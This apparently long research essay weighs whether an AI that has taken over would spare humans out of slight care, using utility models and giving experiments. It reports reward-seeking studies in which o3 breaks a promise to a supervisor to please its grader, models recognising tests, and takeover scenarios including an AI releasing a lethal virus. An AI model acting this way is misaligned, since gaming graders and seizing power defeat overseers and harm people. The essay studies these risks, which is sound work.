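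So a trace of kindness could disappear even if it did no harm to performance, if kind responses tended to be worse for some other reason. Kindness would spread without improving performance itself if patient, careful responses were both kinder and more successful. Christiano's argument covers only selection against the trace itself, and nobody yet knows whether these side effects would favor kindness or work against it.

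Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. Attention to the grader can be reinforced on every kind of task, whereas a trick that helps with only one kind is reinforced only there. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very rare.

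AIs won't necessarily become reward-seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that would do about equally well in training, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also reward the traits they want. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to teach traits like truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. The resulting models beat a comparable baseline on over 80% of more than 50 separate tests.

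### Models that side with their grader

A model whose goal is honesty and one whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI leaders who valued honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who valued finishing tasks by any means. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused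 on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Belief about the grader shifted the early version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version's reasoning often showed that it was choosing what the grader wanted.

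Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leaders as training went on. When the documents set users against leaders and left out the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that training increased the grader's influence in particular, rather than just making the model more responsive to whatever it read. In another test, an open model trained to cheat on tests followed the grader far more than the unmodified version did, with an average shift of 86 points compared with 33.

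The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The study was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results may be right.

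The o3 result supports Soares and Yudkowsky's claim that good behavior in training can depend on something other than good motives. An honest model would have kept its promise whatever it believed about the grader. The result also fits their point about continued training, because the late version was much worse than the early one. However, neither version had the training that is supposed to make a model honest and considerate, so we can learn little from them about how long such motives last once a company has instilled them.

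### From today's models to a superintelligence

These tests detect a model's strong motives much better than its faint ones. Højmark and colleagues ran about 300 trials for each figure in the table, enough to measure a rate to within a few percentage points, but Christiano's argument needs an AI to put a weight of only perhaps a billionth on human welfare. A model that sides with its grader nearly every time could still care that much about people, and giving half its imaginary money to a stranger doesn't show that a model cares at all. Making help free, as with the Berkeley students, would reveal so faint a motive in an agent with steady preferences, but a model that gives very different answers after one changed word doesn't have preferences steady enough for this to work.

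Models can also often detect when they are being tested. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model chose to follow the user because it predicted that graders would reward that. A model might split $100 equally with a stranger for the same reason. This is why the researchers changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt. Most dictator games with language models lack a similar precaution.

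It is hard to predict what even a thorough reward-seeker would do after a takeover, because it would have no human grader left to please. Højmark and colleagues warn that the behavior of such a system would then no longer be tied to what its developers intended, and that in the extreme it might seize control of the reward process itself. If it did and still had resources to spare, some faint residual preference might determine how it used them, and we could not infer that preference from its training scores.

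Carlsmith draws more comfort from current models. He thinks people who count every disturbing incident as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases where models behave well in unfamiliar situations. He notes that misbehaving models have mostly pursued goals people can recognize, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown, and he has yet to see a worrying case where a model pursued a truly alien goal. But he mainly hopes that AIs will refuse to seize power. He accepts that optimizing hard for slightly wrong long-term values would leave a world of almost no value to humans, unless those values included something exactly right and gave it real weight.

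An AI that has taken over is also not typical. Its makers didn't want it to seize power, so their training must have failed in some way. Evidence that training usually works is therefore less reassuring about this AI, and how much less depends on how the training failed. An AI that learned a distorted version of what its makers wanted would probably still care somewhat about people. One that had unrelated goals and behaved well only to avoid correction might not care about them at all, even though it would have seemed just as kind before the takeover.

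## Is slight care enough to pay a slight cost?

An AI that puts some small value on human survival might still let people die, because even a tiny share of its vast resources could be worth a lot to it. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes compared this to buying fruit. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their grocery money on apples. Even a shopper who likes some variety might be satisfied with their five favorite fruits and never buy their tenth favorite.

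The commenter imagined that preserving Earth would require the AI to give up one galaxy. On Ord's figures, a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies. The AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer the galaxies to the humans.

The price of giving in the dictator games compares the giver's loss with the recipient's gain, whereas "a billionth of its resources" compares the AI's loss with what the AI owns. A billionaire who buys an apple for $1,000 gives up only a millionth of their wealth but still pays far too much.

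### When the AI values every star equally

Let *R* be all the resources the AI could eventually have, *c* the share it would lose by sparing humans, and *w* the value it puts on human survival. With linear utility, the AI values each additional unit of resources as much as the last. If it spares people, it ends up with (1 − *c*)*R* in resources plus *w*. If it doesn't, it ends up with *R*. So it spares them only if

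(1 − *c*)*R* + *w* > *R*, which simplifies to *w* > *cR*

Suppose *c* is a billionth and the AI values human survival as much as a million stars, however many stars it could own. If it could only ever own 1,000 stars, it would spare people, since that would mean giving up only a millionth of a star. At 10¹⁵ stars, it would have to give up a million stars, exactly what survival is worth to it. At 10²² stars, which is within Ord's range for the reachable universe, it would have to give up 10 trillion stars, and it would let people die.

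An agent with absolute caring values something at a fixed amount of resources and gives it up once keeping it would take more than that.

The calculation assumes that the AI's loss grows with *R*, which is true of delay but not of sunlight. The Sun is one star however many others the AI can reach, so an AI that valued human survival at a million stars would leave us the Sun. But with 10²² stars within reach, it would lose about 170 billion of them by delaying a month, so it would accept a delay of only about 16 seconds.

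### When each extra star is worth less

An AI with logarithmic utility gains the same satisfaction from each doubling of its resources, so an extra star matters less the more it has. It spares people if

ln[(1 − *c*)*R*] + *w* > ln *R*

Subtracting ln *R* from both sides leaves *w* > −ln(1 − *c*). When *c* is small, the right-hand side is almost exactly *c*, so the condition is roughly *w* > *c*.

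This condition doesn't depend on *R*. If *c* is a billionth, *w* only has to be more than a billionth, whether the AI can reach one star or 10²². Doubling its resources would add about 0.69 to its utility, so human survival would need to be worth only about one 700-millionth as much to it as a doubling.

This is relative caring, in which an agent will spend a fixed fraction of its resources on something no matter how rich the agent is. Here the fraction is 1 − *e*^(−*w*), which is close to *w* when *w* is small.

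Utility can also have an upper limit. Suppose an AI's satisfaction from resources *x* is *x*/(*x* + *K*), which gets closer and closer to 1 as *x* grows. *K* is the amount of resources that leaves it half satisfied. If it loses a small share *c*, its satisfaction falls by about

*cRK* / (*R* + *K*)²

The loss peaks at *c*/4 when *R* equals *K*, then shrinks as the AI gets richer. The table shows how large *w* must be for each AI to spare humans when *c* is a billionth. The three rows use different units, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

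| Utility from resources | 1 star within reach | 1 million stars | 10²² stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with *w* in stars | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 10¹³ |
| Logarithmic | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Bounded, half satisfied at 1 million stars | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁵ |

An AI with bounded utility and 10²² stars would spare harmless people for almost any positive *w*, because more stars would hardly matter to it. Losing everything would still matter, so if leaving people alive created a one-in-a-billion chance of that, *w* would have to be more than about a billionth.

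Relative caring is possible even without diminishing returns, since an AI might value every star equally but consider its whole future slightly better if it hadn't killed everyone at the start. If sparing people multiplies the value of all its resources by (1 + *w*), it will spare them when (1 − *c*)(1 + *w*) > 1, which again means roughly *w* > *c*.

Impatience can make *c* much larger. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value it got by about 0.08%, which is about 50 million times the share of galaxies it would lose. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over and be more willing to accept deals with humans.

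### When killing is against the rules

An AI might instead treat not killing as a constraint, so that it considers only plans that don't kill anyone and picks the best of those. It would then spare people however much this set back its other goals, and *w* would be irrelevant.

Such a rule would have to cover side effects, since heat from the AI's factories could kill people even if the AI didn't mean to kill them. But nearly every large project has some chance of causing a death, so a rule against all risk of death would stop the AI from doing almost anything. The rule would need some limit on acceptable risk, and if that limit was looser when more was at stake, the size of the universe would matter again. The rule would also have to stop the AI from building a successor that didn't follow it.

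### Does slight care mean a slight share?

Greenblatt replied to the fruit objection that by slight care he meant caring enough to give up between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources. He said he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. An AI that cared in this way would accept small losses in the decisions it actually faced. He called the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference, and agreed that the vast resources at stake could outweigh an AI's slight preference for preserving Earth.

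On this definition, an agent with slight care would almost automatically accept a slight loss. The disagreement is over whether an AI would care in this way. Greenblatt thinks it plausibly would, because people do. He argues that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone took so little. But he accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare the matter that people are using.

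The evidence on human giving partly supports him. In the Spanish lottery experiment, gifts grew almost in proportion to the prize, which is much closer to relative caring than to absolute caring, though the range of prizes was tiny compared with an AI's possible wealth. Most people's refusal to kill for a galaxy might also come from a rule against murder, so it is weak evidence of how they weigh costs.

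The commenter who raised the fruit objection replied that relative caring describes humans well but is "a bad fit for generic RL agents", meaning AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Another commenter thought an advanced mind was very unlikely to care in this way, because the same insensitivity to scale would badly damage its general abilities.

The argument about abilities seems weak. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A gambler who maximizes expected wealth on each toss will bet everything every time and almost certainly go broke, while one who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth will bet 20% of their money each time and almost certainly grow rich in the long run. So an agent can value each extra dollar less than the last and still be very good at making money.

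Reinforcement learning pushes an AI toward the highest expected score, but that score doesn't measure how many stars the AI gets, and many training tasks have a maximum score. No training task makes an AI choose between humanity and a real galaxy. Training may therefore put little direct pressure on an AI to value galaxies either more or less.

A stronger argument for expecting absolute caring is Yudkowsky's point that an AI with many goals would keep seeking energy if even one of them were open-ended. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he argues that such a goal is likely because a goal that applies to everything an AI knows about is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort.

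Even a very weak open-ended drive can matter once an AI has enough resources. Suppose an AI has logarithmic utility but also gains an extra 10⁻¹⁵ of utility for each star it owns. With a million stars, this adds only a billionth to its utility, which no experiment would detect. With 10²² stars, losing a billionth of them would lower its utility by about 0.01, so *w* would have to be ten million times larger than without the extra drive. Christiano argued that messy preferences are likely to include a trace of kindness, but they are also likely to include a drive like this.

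An AI could also fail to act on a slight preference if doing so took many steps. The commenter who raised the fruit objection described an AI that chooses somewhat randomly but more often picks the options it prefers. It might fairly often choose to preserve Earth if it could do so in one step. But if preserving Earth took ten steps, and the AI stuck with the plan only 30% of the time at each one, it would finish about six times in a million. This assumes that the AI reconsiders at every step. If it built lasting safeguards early on, they might protect people even if it later changed its mind.

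Greenblatt originally guessed that an AI was 85% likely to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, whether from its own care or from trade with others, and that there was a 20% chance a small motivation wouldn't be enough. In a later comment, he put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to give up more than one ten-billionth of its resources at about 35%. On Ord's figures, one ten-billionth would be enough for a delay of about six months. The person he was debating said niceness was at most 25% likely to save people, and personally put the chance much lower, mainly because we don't know how an AI's values would be structured.

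### A bargain among many drives

An AI's drives might work less like one shopper's tastes and more like people sharing a budget. Economists often model such agreements with Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, usually with a weight for each party's bargaining power. Suppose each drive starts with nothing and values resources linearly. If drive *i* has weight *s*ᵢ and receives *x*ᵢ, the bargain maximizes

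*s*₁ ln *x*₁ + *s*₂ ln *x*₂ + *s*₃ ln *x*₃ + …

When the weights add up to 1, the solution gives each drive the share *s*ᵢ of the total. Bargaining introduces the logarithms even though none of the drives has diminishing returns. If the peach drive has a weight of 5 and the apple drive a weight of 0.05, about 1% of the grocery money would go to apples, whereas the shopper who compares the two fruits spends nothing on apples.

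In this model, a drive to keep people alive can secure their survival if its share of the budget is larger than *c*. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want. With a million equal drives, each would control a millionth of the budget, which is a thousand times what it takes to spare people if *c* is a billionth. With a billion equal drives, each would have only just enough. So if drives do get budget shares, a drive to keep people alive can succeed even when it has many competitors. But the shares probably wouldn't be equal, and a preference that an AI picked up incidentally might get much less than one that its training reinforced every day.

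A superintelligence also might not keep dividing its budget among its motives. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes suspected that an AI reflecting on its goals might let one motive override the others, and gave about a 50% chance that AIs would end up maximizing only their strongest motive. Such an AI would spend nothing out of slight care for humans, because its whole budget would go to the stronger motive.

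The timing of a bargain could matter too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which is mainly about how people with different moral views might share the future, discusses a similar problem. If people bargained now, many could get most of what they want with modest resources, because their most urgent wants are easy to satisfy. Once they were very rich, they would want ever more of something, and a bargain would leave them less satisfied. If the same holds for an AI's drives, an early bargain that neither side could reopen might protect people better than one made after the AI had grown rich.

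An agent with enough resources to act on a slight preference may still not give it enough attention. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations rarely do well at pursuing extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work. The keepers on Stephens Island might have been glad to save the wren if someone had pointed out how easy it was. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to pursue such priorities, but could still care slightly about people and never get around to saving them.

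### When selfish wants run out

An agent may become more generous as it grows richer because it runs out of things to want for itself. Forethought argues that people's selfish wants usually have rapidly diminishing returns, while the returns on their altruistic wants diminish more slowly or not at all. Someone with only a weak wish to do good might therefore spend nearly everything on doing good once they were rich enough.

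Consider a person whose satisfaction is

ln(dollars spent on themselves) + (dollars spent on others) / 1,000,000

When this person has spent *s* dollars on themselves, another dollar adds about 1/*s* to their satisfaction. A dollar spent on others always adds a millionth. So they spend the first million dollars on themselves and everything after that on other people.

| Wealth | Spent on others | Share of wealth |
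|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $999 million | 99.9% |

An economist who studied this person with $500,000 in wealth would think them perfectly selfish, even though they put the same weight on others at every level of wealth.

Real billionaires don't behave like this, since they give away only a small part of their wealth. Forethought estimates that each year they give about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return after inflation. Even allowing for later gifts, they evidently still have unmet selfish wants.

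Selfish wants don't have to run out, either. Forethought gives the example of someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years. Others might collect galaxies, or want more giant works of art than their rivals have. If such a person always got more satisfaction from spending another dollar on themselves than on other people, they would never give anything, however rich they became.

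Christiano makes a related but different argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argues that people who care about the distant future save more and do more to shape later generations, so their preferences should eventually dominate. He thinks people's preferences about the distant future are mostly unselfish. He mentions only in passing that people's concern for others tends to widen as their basic needs are met.

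He also argues that competition doesn't have to eliminate altruism. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. The altruist can compete just as hard and spend the resources on other people later.

That is less encouraging for people who are alive when an AI takes over. A patient altruist might expand as fast as possible and postpone its kindness, but the people on Earth need protection from the start. A superintelligence that wanted to create trillions of happy lives could destroy the biosphere rather than delay its expansion, because each month it waited would mean fewer of those lives.

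The argument from satiable wants works best if everything else the AI wants has rapidly diminishing returns. Another galaxy would then be worth almost nothing to it, so even a very small *w* would be enough. But if one of its other wants is open-ended, the AI will eventually use nearly all its spare resources to satisfy it. More wealth for the AI then helps people only if its concern for them grows with that wealth, as relative caring does.

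Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that if an AI has wants that take few resources to satisfy, developers should satisfy them before any takeover, so that the AI doesn't have to escape their control to get what it wants. It compares these wants to hunger, which is easy to satisfy and doesn't stop someone from being a good person, although almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat. Satisfying them might make a takeover less likely, but it would do much less to protect people from an AI that had already taken over. Such an AI could satisfy all these wants itself and still have almost the whole reachable universe left to use for its other wants.

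## Would slight care be aimed at the people who exist?

An AI could devote a billionth of its resources to something like human welfare and still not keep any existing humans alive. Soares accepts that people might well enjoy their future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in exactly the right way, but he doubts that its care would take that form. Christiano had called care for these agents' preferences "kindness". Soares renamed it "pseudokindness" because he thought the original word brought in too many human associations. An AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on such care would be "pico-pseudokind".

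The definition leaves open what counts as a person's preferences. They could be what the person says they want, what their choices suggest, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky calls an idealized version of the last one coherent extrapolated volition. Soares gives the example of a baby, whose wants mostly concern the next few minutes. An AI trying to satisfy those wants would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up, a question on which the baby has no preference.

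Parents hardly notice this problem because they already share a rough idea of what a good childhood is. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human niceness includes many such details, and that a very different mind would probably have different ones.

### Ways to give people what they want

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has picked up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". They list several ways it might act on this preference, which they offer as illustrations, not predictions.

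The AI might grant people any wish that fits within a small budget of energy and matter. But if eight billion people each get a wish, one of them could end humanity by wishing for its destruction. The AI could prevent this by keeping people apart, but they could still ruin their own lives. For example, a grieving man might wish never to feel sad again, and afterwards be unable to see what he had lost. Soares worries about people getting power before wisdom, like teenagers who could permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy. People might approve of every change they make and still end up in a state they would have rejected at the start.

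The AI might instead govern people by the values of the 2020s, when its training began. Many people would like this at first. But someone who had locked in the values of the 1820s would have preserved a world that widely accepted slavery, and our descendants might object to some of our values as we now object to slavery.

Or the superintelligence might let people change, but steer the changes toward its own tastes. Each push could be too small for anyone to resent, and each generation might be happy with what it had become, even if people today would find the final result horrible.

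The AI might also count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. The world's topsoil holds roughly 440 quintillion of them, or about 55 billion for each human. If the AI gave every animal an equal vote, human wishes would have almost no influence.

In most of these cases, though, people survive. Granting unlimited wishes could kill everyone, but an AI that froze our values or slowly reshaped us would have to keep us alive to do it. So the examples are better evidence that slight care could lead to a bad future than that it would fail to prevent extinction. One participant in the debate also argued that not wanting to die is such a simple and deep human preference that almost any way of reading our preferences should pick it up.

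### How larger preferences bend a small one

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power, they might remove the parasites whose larvae eat animals alive, or at least anesthetize the victims. Governments have cleared one such insect, the New World screwworm, from large parts of North America, though mainly to protect livestock. In the same way, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways.

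Suppose an AI values people getting what they want at *w*. Altering people would satisfy some of its other preferences, which is worth *v* to it, and the altered people would still satisfy a fraction *f* of its original preference. The AI will alter them if

*f* × *w* + *v* > *w*, which simplifies to *v* > (1 − *f*) × *w*

If *w* is a billionth and *f* is 0.9, *v* only has to exceed a tenth of a billionth. So care strong enough to outweigh a tiny sacrifice of resources can still be outweighed by another faint preference about what people should be like.

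Much depends on *f*. If the AI cares about what the existing people want, altering them against their will satisfies little of that preference, and *f* is close to zero or even negative. If it just likes having contented humans around, *f* might be above 1, because the AI could make people easier to please. It would then alter them even if it had no other reason to.

A commenter on Redwood Research's notes suggested that an AI might satisfy a preference for living humans with a substitute that takes fewer resources, as a plush toy can satisfy a child who wants a pet. This is a danger if the AI wants the experience of having humans around, but a substitute wouldn't satisfy an AI that wants real humans to get what they want.

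Soares doubts that even humans are pseudokind in the sense that would save us. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilization, we would teach it about friendship before granting its wishes. An agent with a small budget for helping others can therefore spend none of it on what they want, if something it considers slightly better is available at the same price.

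With a vast universe available, however, an AI that liked an improved version of humanity could create trillions of improved humans elsewhere and leave the originals alone. Soares is skeptical of a similar possibility, in which we copy the alien civilization and treat the two copies differently. Creating improved humans elsewhere also wouldn't protect the originals if the AI objected to unimproved humans existing at all, as many people object to parasites eating animals alive.

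### Better beings than us

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks that even an agent with sincere concern for existing people might lose it after long reflection. The people alive today are a tiny sample of all the minds that could exist, and an agent that thought hard about kindness might see no reason to favor them over possible minds it found more deserving. Habryka thinks that after such reflection he would more likely than not stop giving special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

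Habryka expects that an AI with some care for humans would direct it at an exaggerated ideal of a human. Biologists call an exaggerated version of a natural trigger a superstimulus. Some birds, for example, will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. For a language model, he speculates, the ideal human might be a mind far better than ours at producing internet text.

Christiano took this to be a form of utilitarianism, since it treats existing and possible beings alike, and said he doesn't believe people would lose 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had time to reflect. Habryka replied that he meant something broader. He thinks a superintelligence might abandon ideas like "agent", "preference" and "existing", much as we abandoned the idea of spirits that make plants grow. A person from an earlier age might be shocked that we do nothing for these spirits,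 but we ignore them because we stopped thinking that spirits were a useful way to describe the world, not because we decided that their interests were unimportant.

The comparison seems weak to me in one respect because, unlike the spirits, people exist. Doctors kept caring about patients after giving up the theory that four bodily fluids cause disease. A superintelligence might likewise find "preference" a crude idea and still care about whatever in our brains the word described.

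Other participants argued that an AI with any kindness would guide its own reflection toward a kind result, just as someone who values their friends wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made them stop caring about those friends. But this protects us only if the AI can foresee the change and cares enough to prevent it. If concern for existing people makes up only a billionth of its motivation, that concern may have very little influence over how the AI revises its values.

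Greenblatt uses a similar idea to reach a more hopeful conclusion. He argues in Redwood Research's notes that an AI is unlikely to want to do something terrible to living people in particular, because on reflection it would probably prefer less specific goals. But a wish to protect living people in particular is just as specific, so reflection might weaken that wish too.

### Would it stop if people objected?

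Christiano thinks Soares makes the target sound much narrower than it is. He says that if ordinary people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated the help, the people would try something else. He accepts that some utilitarians might "help" people in a way that most of those people would consider as bad as murder, at least before thinking it through, but he considers this unusual.

An AI could also avoid killing everyone without working out what people would want after ideal reflection. Christiano points out that attempts to respect others' preferences often involve ideas like autonomy and self-determination. People can make it clear that they don't want to die next week even if they can't agree on what a good society looks like in 10,000 years.

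Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree that the target could be simple to describe. They accept that developers wouldn't need to list every human value, because an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. But they think current training methods are far too crude to instill such a goal reliably. Christiano's argument requires only a trace of a much less ambitious goal.

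Another participant asked why an AI that was worried about getting our preferences wrong wouldn't just leave us alone. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks AIs trained on human culture might well learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if none existed, but it would leave us alone because we were already here, and would do the same for a civilization of octopuses. This is an alternative to Habryka's view because it gives existing beings a protection that possible ones don't have.

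But an AI that was expanding its industry would have to do more to leave people alone than just ignore them. It would have to limit the heat it produced, keep sunlight reaching Earth, and probably stop people from building a rival. Leaving people alone could also go badly if they were in the wrong environment. In another of the supplement's examples, the AI scans everyone's brain, puts the copies in a simulated world and doesn't interfere. The first people to master that world then become its permanent dictators.

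People who try to help also don't always stop when the recipients object. From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools meant to replace their languages and cultures. Officials often said this was for the children's good, and many families resisted. Researchers have documented more than 4,000 deaths. The schools also served the government's interest in land and control, but belief in their benefits made it easier to ignore the families' objections.

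Someone else in the debate argued that people learned to care well for one another only because the people being cared for could push back. Generations of badly treated children, patients and spouses complained, and some gained enough power to make others listen. People under a superintelligence could complain but couldn't force it to change. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would develop respect for objections after a takeover, though it might already have learned that respect from human writing.

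Some objections might also persuade us to interfere more. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagined conscious aliens whose morality required them to build a superintelligence that would turn everyone, including their children, into paperclips, and who would strongly resist being stopped. Many humans would probably want to rescue the children anyway, so our respect for what others want has limits.

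### When donors can control the gift

Experiments on giving show that people who want to help often also want to control how their help is used. Economists call this paternalism when the giver restricts the recipient's choices for the recipient's own good. In *Paternalistic giving* (Gangadharan, Grossman and colleagues, 2018), donors preferred to give goods instead of cash whatever their motive, though how paternalistic they were varied with that motive.

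Givers also want control when the recipient is someone close to them. *Directed Giving* (2016) describes dictator games with large stakes in urban Mozambique, in which the recipient was the person closest to the giver outside their household. When givers could choose goods, they gave a large part of their gifts in goods, and they gave more in total than when they could give only cash. Their comments afterwards suggested that they wanted to control how the recipient used the gift. So wanting to shape someone's life can make a giver both more generous and less respectful.

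In an experiment on giving to recipients of different ethnicities, Jones (2017), in *Paternalism and Ethnicity in Giving*, found that almost 60% of donors restricted their donation even when doing so was costly. More people gave to Indigenous Australians, who are often negatively stereotyped, when they could impose restrictions.

A larger American experiment was designed to find out why people do this. Participants decided whether someone on food stamps would get food, gift cards, or a choice between the two (Ambuehl 2023, *Paternalism in the Welfare State*). Someone who trusted the recipient's judgment would offer the choice, since the recipient could still take the food. But Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025), in *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, found a widespread desire to limit recipients' choices. Participants' decisions mostly reflected how they felt about restricting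 someone's freedom and their fixed views about what form aid should take, more than concern for the recipient's welfare.

This supports Soares's claim that other preferences distort the wish to help. Participants also misjudged what recipients wanted, which made their choices more restrictive than they intended. A superintelligence would probably make fewer such mistakes, but understanding what people want wouldn't remove its own views about what they should have.

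Helpers may also judge others by their own ideals. In 2021, Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels let people decide whether someone else could choose from options that paid sooner, options that paid more later, or both. People often removed the options that paid sooner, apparently to make the other person's choices match their own aspirations. The formal model in *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) allows for this, because a helper's measure of someone else's welfare can include her own preferences.

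People become more controlling when they think the recipient is less mentally capable. Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping* describes a study in which participants chose between paternalistic and less restrictive versions of six policies. They picked the paternalistic version 28% of the time for themselves, 38% for another employee and 65% for a child. A superintelligence would have better grounds than any of these participants for thinking it knew best. The trend suggests that it might be more controlling toward us, though we can't extrapolate from children to humanity with much confidence.

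Other evidence favors Christiano. In a 2023 study by Björn Bartling and colleagues, Americans could intervene when another person had misunderstood their options and was about to choose one they didn't want. A large majority were willing to give the person correct information, but only a minority would take away the choice. So people seem much more willing to help someone choose well than to overrule them, at least when they can do either.

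A donor who gives food instead of money still usually leaves the recipient better off. None of these experiments let donors alter the recipient, so we can't tell how far donors would have gone with more power. The experiments suggest that slight care from an AI would come with conditions, but not that the conditions would be as bad as death.

### What counts as death?

Soares conceded that an AI might keep people around and warp them, based on the argument that an AI's stray drives might often turn out to be preferences about existing agents. He also gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would confine people and give them power before wisdom.

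Part of the remaining disagreement was about words. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans, but that if it replaced us with an improved imitation, he would still count that as killing us. Someone could therefore agree with him about what the AI would do and still disagree about whether people had survived.

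Greenblatt's definition of death in Redwood Research's notes is also broad, and depends heavily on consent.

| What happens to a person | Does Greenblatt count it as death? |
|---|---|
| The AI keeps them alive in a shelter, otherwise unchanged | No |
| The AI replaces their body with a running digital copy, and they would accept this on reflection | No |
| The AI does the same, and they would not accept it | Yes |
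| The AI stores a scan of their brain and never runs it | Yes |
| The AI rewires their brain, without consent, so that they approve of everything it does | Yes |

If the AI later created new humans with no real connection to those alive now, that wouldn't count as survival either.

Soares said most people he meets doubt that a digital copy would be them, and would call it death if an AI destroyed their body and ran a copy later. For this reason, he said that everyone would die and didn't mention stored brains or alien zoos. He later accepted that omitting these possibilities might mislead people, and considered adding a footnote. In earlier comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a critic had argued that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and that it would be deceptive to predict near-certain death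 without believing it.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought most people would choose to become digital copies once they understood the offer, and that an AI able to predict this might upload them without asking. Another commenter pointed out that many religious people would find this more frightening than ordinary death. Greenblatt thinks it would be natural for a slightly caring AI not to upload people who considered uploading to be death, because keeping them physically alive would take only slightly more of its resources.

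Life in a zoo is a different problem, because the people there would be alive. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that we shouldn't want this even from a kind owner, because a well-treated pet still depends on its owner's goodwill and has no protection if the owner changes its mind.

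Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Greenblatt says that counting all uploading without informed consent as death would make little difference to his estimates. Christiano thinks the distinction matters if an AI will devote only a trillionth of its resources to people, but that with a billionth it could keep their bodies alive as well. Soares still thought the most likely result was that people would simply be dead.

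## What could override a slight preference for human survival?

Greenblatt estimates that a patient AI with no rivals would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources by sparing people, so a very weak preference for human survival might be enough. In other situations, the AI could lose a thousandth or a twentieth of everything it wanted by sparing them, and a weak preference would not be enough.

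### Killing to win

Suppose an AI has a 98% chance of taking over if it spares people and a 99% chance if it first releases a lethal virus. It will hold back only if it values human survival at more than about 1% of everything it could gain by taking over. That is ten million times as much care as it would need to give up a billionth of those gains to spare people. Greenblatt calls a motivation large if it exceeds a thousandth and thinks an AI has about a 30% chance of having one, but a motivation of a thousandth would still be too weak here.

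An AI that was almost certain to win even without the virus would gain much less from using it. Christiano therefore thinks weak AIs are the most likely to kill people in order to win, and adds that they might carry out threats to make humans back down. Greenblatt also expects weaker AIs to kill more people. He says that failed takeover attempts could kill many people before one succeeded, and that an AI whose hold on power was still slightly insecure might exterminate people after taking over.

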